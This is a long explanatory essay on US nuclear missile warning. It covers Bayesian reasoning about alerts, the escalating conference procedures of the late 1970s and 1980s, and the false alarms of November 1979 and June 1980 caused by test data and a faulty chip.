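Unlike Wald's test, a warning officer's decision has a deadline. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst who must choose between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. The analyst revises the probability of an attack after each signal and decides whether to wait based on that probability and the lead time the response needs. As the deadline approaches, the analyst may have to act on evidence that earlier would have justified waiting.

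A more serious problem is that some errors persist from one sweep to the next. If sunlight reflects steadily from a cloud, each sweep will detect the same bright point for the same reason, so ten sweeps contain little more information than one. A program that treats the sweeps as independent will nevertheless calculate a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 after ten sweeps and a million after 20.

Waiting can rule out only some false alarms. Suppose that one false alarm in ten comes from a source that imitates an attack for as long as anyone watches. Watching can eliminate the other nine, but it cannot raise the likelihood ratio above 10. The same arithmetic makes the second sensor in the table weak. Once the other nine are eliminated, more time helps only if it brings evidence that the persistent source would not reproduce, as when the officers dealing with the moon echo could see that the computer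 predicted no impacts.

### Blair's model, and what a crisis does to it

In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, treated attack warning as a problem in Bayesian reasoning. Leaders begin with some expectation of an attack (the prior). Each report from the warning system changes that expectation by an amount that depends on the system's error rates, and the updated expectation becomes the prior for the next report.

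If p is the current probability of an attack, m the probability that a sensor misses a real one, and f the probability that it reports an attack when there is none, then a positive report changes p to

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

If both error rates are 10 per cent, each positive report multiplies the odds of an attack by nine. Suppose one officer initially puts the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 and another puts it at one in 10. After three independent positive reports, the first puts it at 42 per cent and the second at 99 per cent. After five, both are above 98 per cent. Blair applied the same reasoning to intelligence failures in a later article. *The Logic of Intelligence Failure* (2009), a summary of that article, notes that repeated revision tends to bring beliefs closer to reality, and does so faster when error rates are lower. But a missile warning may provide only two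 or three reports, and if they share a fault, the officers will converge on the wrong answer.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Blair as writing that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. By his account, positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, if intelligence already suggested that war was likely, a positive indication from either satellites or radars could therefore be enough.

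It's reasonable to take a crisis into account, because attacks are more likely in one, but giving it the same weight as a sensor alert is much harder to defend. In the table, alerts from two independent sensors in calm conditions imply a 50 per cent chance of attack, while an alert from one sensor in a crisis implies 9 per cent. NORAD's rule, as Blair describes it, would have classed both as "high confidence". If the sensors share a fault, two alerts in calm conditions imply only about a 1 per cent chance, less than one alert in a crisis. A rule that requires a fixed number of positive sources can't be right in both cases.

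Barrett and colleagues also cite Blair as saying that NORAD was prepared, in a nuclear crisis, to treat the loss of a sensor as a positive indication of attack, because it worried that an unexplained outage might be sabotage. Taken literally, the two rules meant that high tension and a broken sensor could produce a high-confidence assessment before any sensor had detected a missile.

Intelligence from a crisis may also be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick, then a CIA analyst, describes the agency's experiments with the method. Once a government has issued threats and put its forces on alert, it might move troops toward a border merely to increase the pressure. The movements are then almost as likely without an invasion as with one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds of an invasion should hardly change.

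Zlotnick also warned that analysts can count their prior beliefs twice, because they judge whether a report is accurate partly by whether it fits what they already believe. An officer who expects an attack may therefore accept a doubtful radar report, and then treat it as a further reason to expect an attack.

### The alarm and the person behind it

The discussion so far has treated the machine as working alone, but an operator often has to examine the alert before it goes further. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied this arrangement in factories, cockpits and power plants, where an automatic monitor makes preprogrammed decisions and alerts a person. They used signal detection theory to analyse the machine and the person as one system. The threshold that gives the best results for the machine alone may give poor results when the machine and the person work together.

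If the machine's threshold is too high, some real events never reach the operator, and if it is too low, the operator has so many alarms to check that each gets less attention. The human check then becomes less accurate just as more depends on it. A designer who assumes that operators can filter out any number of false alarms without losing accuracy may therefore set the threshold too low.

The machine's threshold also affects how much further evidence an operator should require before believing an alarm. About 14 per cent of the alarms from the main radar on the DEW Line were genuine, so the odds against an alarm being genuine were roughly six to one. If engineers had raised the threshold until half the alarms were genuine, the odds would have been even, and an operator would have needed only a sixth as much further evidence to reach the same confidence. An operator who doesn't know the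 threshold has changed will require the wrong amount of evidence.

People don't necessarily adjust well even when they do know. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that users tend to disregard imperfect automated aids, even when the advice would help them. Falcone and colleagues worry instead that operators will trust the machine too much, especially when they can't examine the raw data. An operator who sees only the machine's verdict has no evidence to add, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, however experienced they are, although it might be recorded as human confirmation.

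### What if nobody can estimate the chance of an attack?

All these calculations need a prior probability of attack, but no nuclear-armed country has ever suffered a nuclear attack from which to estimate one. *What Are the Odds* (2013) says that classical statistics are "woefully inadequate" for so little data, and turns to Bayesian methods instead. These let an analyst start from a judgement, which may be wrong. The summary of *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the American command system, acknowledges that, with little evidence, the probabilities of attacks and sensor errors may be "fuzzy".

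Historical data on other wars only partly fill the gap. Standley and colleagues used wars between states since 1816 to estimate an 8.8 per cent annual chance of an attack on NATO. In their data, about 2.2 per cent of such wars killed between one million and ten million of a defending country's combatants. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.002 attacks of that size a year, close to the table's invented figure for calm periods. But most of those wars took place before nuclear weapons existed. Deterrence may since have made such attacks much rarer, or missiles may have made the rare ones much worse, and these data can't establish whether either happened.

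Zlotnick answered critics of numerical estimates by saying that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to notice. Similarly, any fixed rule for escalating an alert implies some combination of a prior probability of attack and a judgment of how bad a false alarm would be relative to a missed attack, even if its designers never wrote either down.

The same calculation can also show how likely an attack would have to be for an action to make sense. With the invented costs, a single alert justifies a conference unless leaders expect fewer than one attack in a million years, and hardly anyone is that optimistic. Launching missiles after two independent alerts makes sense only if leaders expect about one attack a year. If the sensors share the one-in-ten fault, leaders would have to expect about two a week. People can therefore disagree about the prior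 by a factor of 100 and still agree on holding the conference and not launching the missiles.

The objection is stronger for actions between these extremes. If scrambling the bombers needlessly is a thousandth as bad as losing them on the ground, the break-even point after one alert is about 0.001 attacks a year, which is the rate assumed for calm conditions. Someone who thinks attacks are ten times rarer than that would keep the bombers on the runway, while someone who thinks they are ten times more common would scramble them. More precise sensors can't settle that disagreement, so whoever sets the threshold for scrambling has to choose between the two estimates in advance.

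## What does each alert level set in motion in the United States?

In the late 1970s and 1980s, the United States tied its responses to three levels of emergency conference call, each involving more senior people than the last. The fullest official description is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who had investigated a run of false alarms. Marsh's thesis, written five years later, adds detail and describes how the procedure had changed.

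Four command posts took part from the start: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its backup at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

| | Missile Display Conference | Threat Assessment Conference | Missile Attack Conference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could convene it | A duty officer at any of the four posts | NORAD's commander or the Pentagon duty officer | NORAD's commander or the Pentagon center (sources differ) |
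| On what condition | A possible launch, ambiguous data or a change to the sensors | NORAD finds a possible threat to North America | NORAD finds that an attack is probably under way |
| Who joined | Duty officers | Senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a White House communications officer | All senior officials, including the president |
| Protective actions | None tied to the call itself, but bomber crews might already be starting engines | First steps to help forces survive, such as readying airborne command posts | White House evacuation, on top of the earlier steps |
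| How it ended | NORAD's commander decided whether there was a threat | NORAD found no threat, or the call moved up a level | No precedent, because nobody had ever convened one |

### From the duty officers to the president

Missile Display Conferences were everyday events. Sensors sent launch data to NORAD automatically. The Pentagon center then opened a conference while NORAD's duty director checked with the sensor sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). According to Marsh, four specialist teams at NORAD helped with the check. One called the sites to ask whether the detection was valid, and another compared it with more than 4,000 known objects in space. The other two looked for solar activity and relevant intelligence.

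Most of these conferences were routine. Officers held one whenever they moved or reconfigured a sensor, because the change might produce odd readings. They held others when a sensor picked up something that turned out to be harmless.

If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference. Hart and Goldwater say the decision to convene one was the commander's, but they also report that the Pentagon duty officer convened the June 1980 conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Most likely, the conference normally depended on NORAD's judgement, but the Pentagon center could also convene one on its own initiative.

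The president was not on the call at this level. A White House notification table from February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, lists the duty officer of the White House Communications Agency as the only White House participant. That officer then alerted Odom. For a Missile Attack Conference, the table also lists the national security adviser, and the president joined if the most senior person on the call asked for him.

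Officials rehearsed the third level even though they had never used it. The National Security Archive (2024) describes an exercise on 6 October 1977 in which President Carter joined a Missile Attack Conference simulating a Soviet ICBM attack. More than 20 people were on the line, and David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, remembered Carter asking how he could take advice from people he didn't know. Carter also found the handbook of retaliation options too complicated and wanted a shorter checklist. Brzezinski then told the Pentagon to limit the number of participants in future exercises.

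### The confidence assessment

NORAD's commander summed up the evidence in a confidence assessment that helped determine which conference came next. According to Marsh, the commander reported high confidence if the detection met the dual phenomenology test and low confidence otherwise.

Marsh is less clear about what followed. In one passage, high confidence leads to a Missile Attack Conference. In her timeline of an attack, the commander calls that conference even with low confidence if the second detection is slow, so that the president can start considering a response. Under the 1977 White House table, which included a third level, "medium", a Threat Assessment Conference became a Missile Attack Conference "immediately" if NORAD's assessment was medium or high. The president could apparently be on the call before a second kind of sensor had detected anything, although Marsh expected any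 president to be reluctant to retaliate on a low-confidence report.

The two-sensor condition had an exception for other actions too. *Defensive Watch*, written by an Air Force officer, explains that no significant action was taken until a second source verified the satellites' detection, unless there was early and substantial evidence from a single source. The article does not define "substantial".

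The word "confidence" caused confusion. During the Mount Hebo false alarm of October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported the launch with "high confidence". The predicted impact was in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski, Odom (1979) recalled hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system". He added that another radar had reported a track with high confidence a few weeks earlier. That report was accurate, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit.

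In both cases, "high confidence" seems to have meant that the radar was working properly and tracking a real object. That is much weaker than high confidence in an attack, and someone woken at four in the morning could easily confuse the two. Read literally, the 1977 table required the officers to move the October call straight to a Missile Attack Conference, but they did not do so.

### Which steps followed from a rule?

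Some protective actions followed directly from a rule. Until June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. The crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, the command did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice because the aircraft would have very few minutes to escape a real attack.

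Other actions depended on the level of the conference. In June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because a Threat Assessment Conference was in progress, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. A Missile Attack Conference would have activated "Opal", the White House emergency plan, as soon as the call came in. The White House had been practising Opal with helicopter evacuations. Although people carried out all these steps, the escalation was in effect automatic.

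More drastic steps needed a judgement. The head of the Strategic Air Command could order the bombers into the air to save them, but Marsh writes that he could do so only if NORAD's commander found a threat. One commander therefore assessed the attack and another protected the bombers. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep assessment and response separate because both would have to be done at a moment of extreme pressure and they required different kinds of thinking.

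Officers sometimes used judgement where the rules left no room for it. During the October 1979 alarm, Odom wrote, the Pentagon duty officer should "technically" have placed a NUCFLASH call, a special conference for accidental or unexplained missile launches that would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The alarm was false, so he was right to spare the three officials the call, but in a real attack the same hesitation would have used up some of the few minutes they had to respond.

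After the June 1980 alarms, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors under most conditions before alerting the bomber crews. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, an Air Force talking paper from that month, gives a stricter condition, under which the Strategic Air Command would not change its posture until NORAD reported a set level of confidence, apparently medium or high, or until warning data arrived directly from the sensors. The paper also records that the Joint Chiefs had redefined the conferences.

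### The night of 14 March 1980

The Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands, one of which seemed at first to threaten North America, show how the levels worked in practice. Odom's memo to Brzezinski the next day gives the times:

- At 9:30 p.m. in Washington, the Strategic Air Command changed its readiness.
- At 9:32, the Pentagon center convened the Threat Assessment Conference. In the same minute, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the president could direct the forces, began to roll.
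- By 9:33, Odom was on the call.
- At about 9:37, the conference ended, because the predicted impacts were now in Kamchatka.

The Strategic Air Command acted two minutes before the conference began, so the conference can't have triggered its response. The command was more likely following its standing rule about any indication of attack. The timing of the aircraft's movement suggests that it was linked to the conference, though Odom doesn't report who gave the order.

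A single foreign test launch would normally have led to a Missile Display Conference at most. This one prompted a higher-level conference because the fan of predicted impact points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the higher-level conference, but he judged from what he heard on the line that convening it was prudent. The false alarm had little effect beyond moving a command aircraft and changing the Strategic Air Command's readiness, and nobody called the president.

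The official accounts differ on the number of missiles. Odom mentions two, while Hart and Goldwater report four, fired as part of Soviet troop training. They also date the event to 15 March, probably because military logs use Greenwich time, in which it was already 2:32 the next morning.

### How often officers convened each conference

Marsh obtained these annual counts from NORAD:

| Year | Routine Missile Display Conferences | Missile Display Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat Assessment Conferences |
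| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats but only six Threat Assessment Conferences. They never convened a Missile Attack Conference.

The number of conferences about possible threats rose nearly sixfold, but Marsh gives three reasons to doubt that the danger grew as fast. More sensitive sensors had come into service, and operators had to keep calibrating and testing them. The Soviet Union was testing more missiles. The Joint Chiefs had also revised the criteria for convening a Missile Display Conference. The first and third reasons would have raised the count even if Soviet launches had not changed, so the figures partly reflect where the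 Americans had set their threshold.

Marsh doesn't estimate how much each reason contributed. The changes of June 1980 can't explain the whole rise, because Hart and Goldwater counted 69 conferences about possible threats in the first half of that year, almost as many as in all of 1979. The second half had 80.

Threat Assessment Conferences, by contrast, fell from six in the first four years to none in the next three, even though officers held 659 lower-level conferences about possible threats in those three years. Here too the procedure had changed. Marsh explains that if a sensor site did not confirm what NORAD's screens showed, the commander would now probably look for a fault in NORAD's own equipment instead of moving up a level.

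That check would catch false data that entered the system after the sensors, as in November 1979 and June 1980. Marsh's further claim that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases does not fit the other records. In October 1979 the launch report came from a radar site, and in March 1980 the missiles were real. A call to the site would probably have confirmed both detections.

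Sources differ slightly on the count for 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists a third Threat Assessment Conference that year, on 6 June. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, supports Marsh's figure of two, because it records that officers contained that alarm at a lower level. Errors continued after 1980 despite the zeros in the count. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false events "have not stopped" and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands still did not process data identically.

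### What is public about today's procedure

The most detailed recent account, Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), is unofficial. It describes how the United States would handle a warning of a Russian attack today. Within minutes of a launch, teams at NORAD and Strategic Command, which replaced the Strategic Air Command in 1992, must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and try to bring senior advisers into a telephone or video conference.

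The Pentagon center may first ask the secretary of defense for approval to notify the president. If the secretary is unavailable, the center can contact the White House directly. Strategic Command can also start the conference, and Blair thinks its commander might call the president's cell phone. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and about ten other senior figures join if they can get on the line in time, but in exercises and real events they sometimes don't. They speak only if the president asks for their views.

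This resembles the 1977 White House table, in which medium confidence was also enough to raise the call to the president's level. But Strategic Command now plays a much larger role in assessing the attack, so the separation that Hart and Goldwater wanted to preserve has weakened.

Blair, like Knight-Boyle, describes officers involving the president before the radar data arrive. If so, "high confidence" no longer requires radar confirmation, at least in the first report. An official document, the 2011 Strategic Command instruction, gave the second sensor a larger role. It used dual phenomenology to set the threat level of a possible missile event detected from space, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*. The two accounts are compatible if the first report is provisional and the radar data then raise or lower its assessment.

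Some protective actions are also public. Defense One (2017) reported that a clock in Strategic Command's operations center shows how long its commander has to escape an incoming missile. The commander would run up a stairway to a waiting vehicle and drive to an E-6B standing ready nearby, a flying command post that can launch land-based and submarine missiles.

Blair refers only to an "emergency conference", and it is unclear whether the three old names are still in use. The evidence needed for medium or high confidence and the actions tied to each level are secret. NORAD has published no recent counts like those Marsh obtained.

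After a foreign launch, the public usually learns only the final assessment. When North Korea tested an ICBM in July 2017, *Statement by Pentagon spokesman Capt. Jeff Davis on North Korea ICBM launch* announced that NORAD had found no threat to North America. More leaked out about another North Korean launch in January 2022. CNN's *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US* reported that the first readings suggested the missile could hit the Aleutian Islands or California, and that the command responsible for defending the United States briefly took steps as if the threat were real. As in March 1980, later data corrected the early estimate.

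## What happened when false data entered the American system?

On 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, American command posts received warnings of a large Soviet missile attack that no sensor had detected. The satellites and radars were working normally, but false data had entered the system between them and the officers' screens. These cases therefore show how the conferences and protective actions worked when an alert was false.

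### 9 November 1979: a simulated war on the live screens

NORAD was testing software for its new warning computers, the 427M system. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test simulated World War III and was meant to use an off-line backup. Instead, simulated launches reached the live system for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

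A memo from Defense Secretary Brown to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), gives the fullest account of the next few minutes. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. Meanwhile, the Pentagon duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference.

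The Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed that the two did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes the conference concluded that the threat was false, and nobody convened a Missile Attack Conference.

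By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the false alarm, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). It's unclear whether they took off under a standing rule or on an officer's judgement. Brown did not say who gave the orders, but he counted both launches among the problems and told Carter that officials were revising the procedures.

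*Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for NATO allies, attributes the fighters' takeoff to "an alert prior to that time". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who later studied these alarms, objected that there had been no earlier alert. But the telegram's preceding sentence gives the time by which every command had confirmed that the data were false, so "that time" may mean the moment the alarm was cleared. In that case, the fighters took off because of the false alarm.

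A more important disagreement is over whether the nuclear forces went on alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's version deserves more weight because he was writing within two weeks of the event and could draw on the commands' own reports, though he also had an interest in reassuring the president. If he is right, it is odd that the bomber crews stayed put, since the Strategic Air Command's standing instruction was to alert them on any indication of an attack. Someone probably held off on alerting them because the sensor data didn't match.

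Sources disagree about what NORAD concluded. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD decided eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "Attack Was Underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation gives the same timing but says NORAD was confident that *no* strategic attack was under way. The second version is far more likely, because the conference had already dismissed the threat by then and a finding of an attack should have brought the president onto the line. The two sentences are so similar that the first may be a misquotation that left out the word "no".

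Nobody fully explained how the test data got into the live system. Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". After a four-month investigation, he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

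### Did Odom wake Brzezinski?

The best-known story about the November alarm comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later defense secretary, who recounts what Brzezinski told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and told Odom to make sure that the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that no other system had detected a launch.

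The National Security Archive accepted this account in 2012 and dated it to 9 November. UPI (2019) also reports that the missiles appeared on the screens at 3 a.m. that day. Gates blames an exercise tape, which points to November, but his other details fit 3 June 1980 better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the displays showed 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles. Odom listened to the conference that night and called it "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. Three calls and two pauses would also have been hard to fit into the six minutes that the November alarm lasted.

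Contemporary evidence for a call in November is weak. Officials told the *New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify senior leaders, and Senator Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had told the president or Brown at the time. Odom's cover note does show that Brzezinski sent Carter a memo about the alarm the following week. Brzezinski or Gates most likely merged two or more night-time alarms into one story. Brzezinski may well have received such a call, but the November date is doubtful.

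### 3 June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the NORAD minicomputer that prepared the messages began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random.

Hart and Goldwater identify the chip as a 74175, a common type that stores four binary digits. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong digit could turn a 0 into a 2. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, and the receiving computers would display it as a number of missiles.

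On 28 May the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The next fault lasted much longer. The following times combine the start time in Hart and Goldwater's report with the intervals in Brown's memo of 7 June, published by the Department of Defense:

- At 2:26 a.m., two submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Strategic Air Command's display. The count rose eighteen seconds later and soon reached 200. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.
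- Before 2:28, the command's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- At 2:32, after the screen had cleared for a while, the command's display showed 2,020 missiles, this time ICBMs.
- At 2:38, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and the duty officer convened a Missile Display Conference. Soon the display showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. The duty officer then moved the call up to a Threat Assessment Conference.
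- At 2:58, the conference ended, and a minute later the Strategic Air Command ended its alert.

The minicomputer sent the false counts without anyone at NORAD approving them. NORAD's screens received data by another route, so its officers saw no missiles. They also had no display showing what their system was sending to everyone else.

The remaining steps followed standing procedure. The duty controller's order to the bomber crews did not depend on NORAD's answer. The crew of the National Emergency Airborne Command Post "automatically initiated actions preparatory to emergency launch", according to a fact sheet that Carter read, published by the National Security Archive. Here "automatically" means that people followed a procedure. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because of the conference and stayed up for several hours.

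People also made decisions that limited the response. The head of the Strategic Air Command told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. The presidential command aircraft had taxied into position for takeoff when a Pentagon watch officer saw that the missiles had disappeared from the display and told its crew to hold.

Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that officers recognised the error within two or three minutes. By then, the crews were already on their way to the bombers. Hart and Goldwater found that the officers had reason to disbelieve the displays because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers changed in ways that made no sense for an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The last two clues arose because the fault was random. A coherent simulation like the one in November would not have produced them, so the sensors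 were the only check that worked in both cases.

That check was incomplete because data from the BMEWS radars, which tracked ICBMs, went only to NORAD. Data from the satellites and the newer Pave Paws radars, built to detect missiles from submarines, went directly to all four command posts. So when the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by BMEWS, the command could check the satellite data itself but had to ask NORAD about the BMEWS radars.

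Late in the conference, the Atlantic Command added another mistake by incorrectly reporting that it too had indications of submarine-launched missiles, according to NORAD's talking paper, published by the National Security Archive. An officer unaware of the error could have taken the report as independent confirmation.

Closing the incident took 32 minutes, slightly longer than an ICBM's flight from Russia. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" even after the officers had decided the data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that arrived after a burst of bad data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

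### 6 June 1980: the fault returns

After the first alarm, engineers added software to recognise the error and stop the transmission. NORAD also ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the new software did not stop the messages.

Displays at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,000 ICBMs, while those at the Pentagon showed six missiles and those at the backup command post in Maryland showed 2,020. Hart and Goldwater put the start of the incident at 3:38 p.m., about eleven minutes earlier than NORAD's talking paper does. The duty controller again sent crews to start their engines, as the standing instruction still required. Two minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence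 in the data.

This time the officers kept the alarm at the lowest conference level. A voice line between the command posts had been open continuously since 3 June, which helped them compare screens and judge the data. The presidential command aircraft did not move, according to the White House memo written that day. The bomber crews were still put on alert, for 17 minutes, because the rule for bombers did not require officers to judge the data first.

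NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This bypassed the faulty minicomputer, but NORAD lost some of the displays that its officers used to assess an attack in detail. The chip remained the main suspected cause, although Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

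### What the investigators found

Before the November alarm, NORAD had recognised the risk of testing on its operational computers and asked for a separate system, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force leased and bought equipment for a test center away from the Cheyenne Mountain command post, at a cost of $16 million. The center began limited operation only in late September 1980, after all three alarms.

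Brown had told Carter in November that new rules on connecting the test computer had made another such incident impossible. But test data entered the system as real twice the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, during a simulation at a new Pave Paws site, a computer treated a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. The next day, staff told an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia to move a switch, and the wrong setting sent test data out as real.

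No military force reacted to either event. Before the second test, NORAD had followed the November precautions by giving every user 72 hours' notice and opening a voice line to them all. These steps did not prevent the error, but they helped officers recognise it at once.

After June, NORAD changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero. Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from each message's contents, which the receiver uses to detect many kinds of corruption. They also added software to compare each outgoing message with its source data, and a display showing NORAD what it was sending. GAO reported in 1981 that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warning messages, a step the computers had previously performed alone.

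GAO also reported that eight contractors had worked on the 427M under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. It said the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that were poorly suited to processing warnings as they arrived. As a result, NORAD had postponed 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely. The project was on course to take 155 months, compared with about 64 for a typical upgrade.

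Hart and Goldwater blamed slow purchasing rules for much of the obsolete equipment. They complained that the military bought warning computers under the same procedures as computers for payroll and leave records. GAO disagreed, finding that the purchasing phase had taken the normal 34 months and that the delays came afterwards. It found no evidence that the rules had caused the false alarms. It attributed the alarms to procedural errors and inadequate checks on outgoing messages, and thought the alarms could have been prevented.

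### Brown's reading and Sagan's

Brown concluded after the November alarm that the warning system was "fundamentally sound". People had used independent data to correct a computer's mistake before it could spread. In June he called the situation "very serious" and wrote that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He still trusted the people, and in the memo of 13 June he recommended telling the public that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information.

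Brown's argument depends on the difference between protective actions and retaliation. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States had kept some armed bombers in the air constantly, which he considered a much more drastic precaution than starting engines on the ground. Launching an attack would have required many further decisions by senior officers and civilian leaders, who had not begun to make them.

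Sagan drew almost the opposite lesson in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms were "normal accidents", failures that complex systems produce even when people try to prevent them. He thought blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician let officials avoid asking why the system could turn such small faults into attack warnings. In his view, the military was reluctant to learn from its mistakes because it had persuaded itself that the system was foolproof.

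The record supports Sagan's view of the organisation. Officials had refused the separate test computer before November, and the first repairs failed in March and June. On 10 November, nobody could have ruled out another false alarm with a different cause, and Brown acknowledged by July 1980 that an unrelated fault might produce one. But the military did learn something from the alarms. It launched ten fighters in November and none in June, and after June it required the Strategic Air Command, under most conditions, to check the sensors before alerting its crews.

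Sagan also thought that officers might have launched the bombers or gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been much more tense. Such a coincidence was possible, since in March 1980 American sensors had detected real Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands, one of which seemed at first to threaten North America. If the chip had failed that night, officers would have had to notice that the sensors showed far fewer missiles than the display before they could dismiss its messages. This takes longer and leaves more room for doubt than seeing that the sensors show nothing.

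That falls well short of showing that a nuclear launch was likely. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" in June. Five years later, Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the system against the "lingering skepticism" that the publicity had caused. They had good reason to object to some retellings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), for example, describes missile crews in November preparing to launch, and American leaders discovering the mistake only when they looked at the raw satellite data. But according to Brown, duty officers found the discrepancy within a minute. Even GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", without explaining how.

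Brown's "no chance" is a stronger claim than three alarms can support. In all three, the sensors were working, the direct lines to the command posts were open, and no real missile complicated the data. The alarms are good evidence that officers could reject false computer data under those conditions, but little evidence about a crisis in which a satellite had failed or officers already expected an attack.

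The Soviet reaction was a further risk that American officers could not control. In *Oral Message by L.I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, Brezhnev (1979) called the November alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply needlessly insulting, and privately warned that false alerts were not rare and that officials had become complacent about them. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, a defense official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

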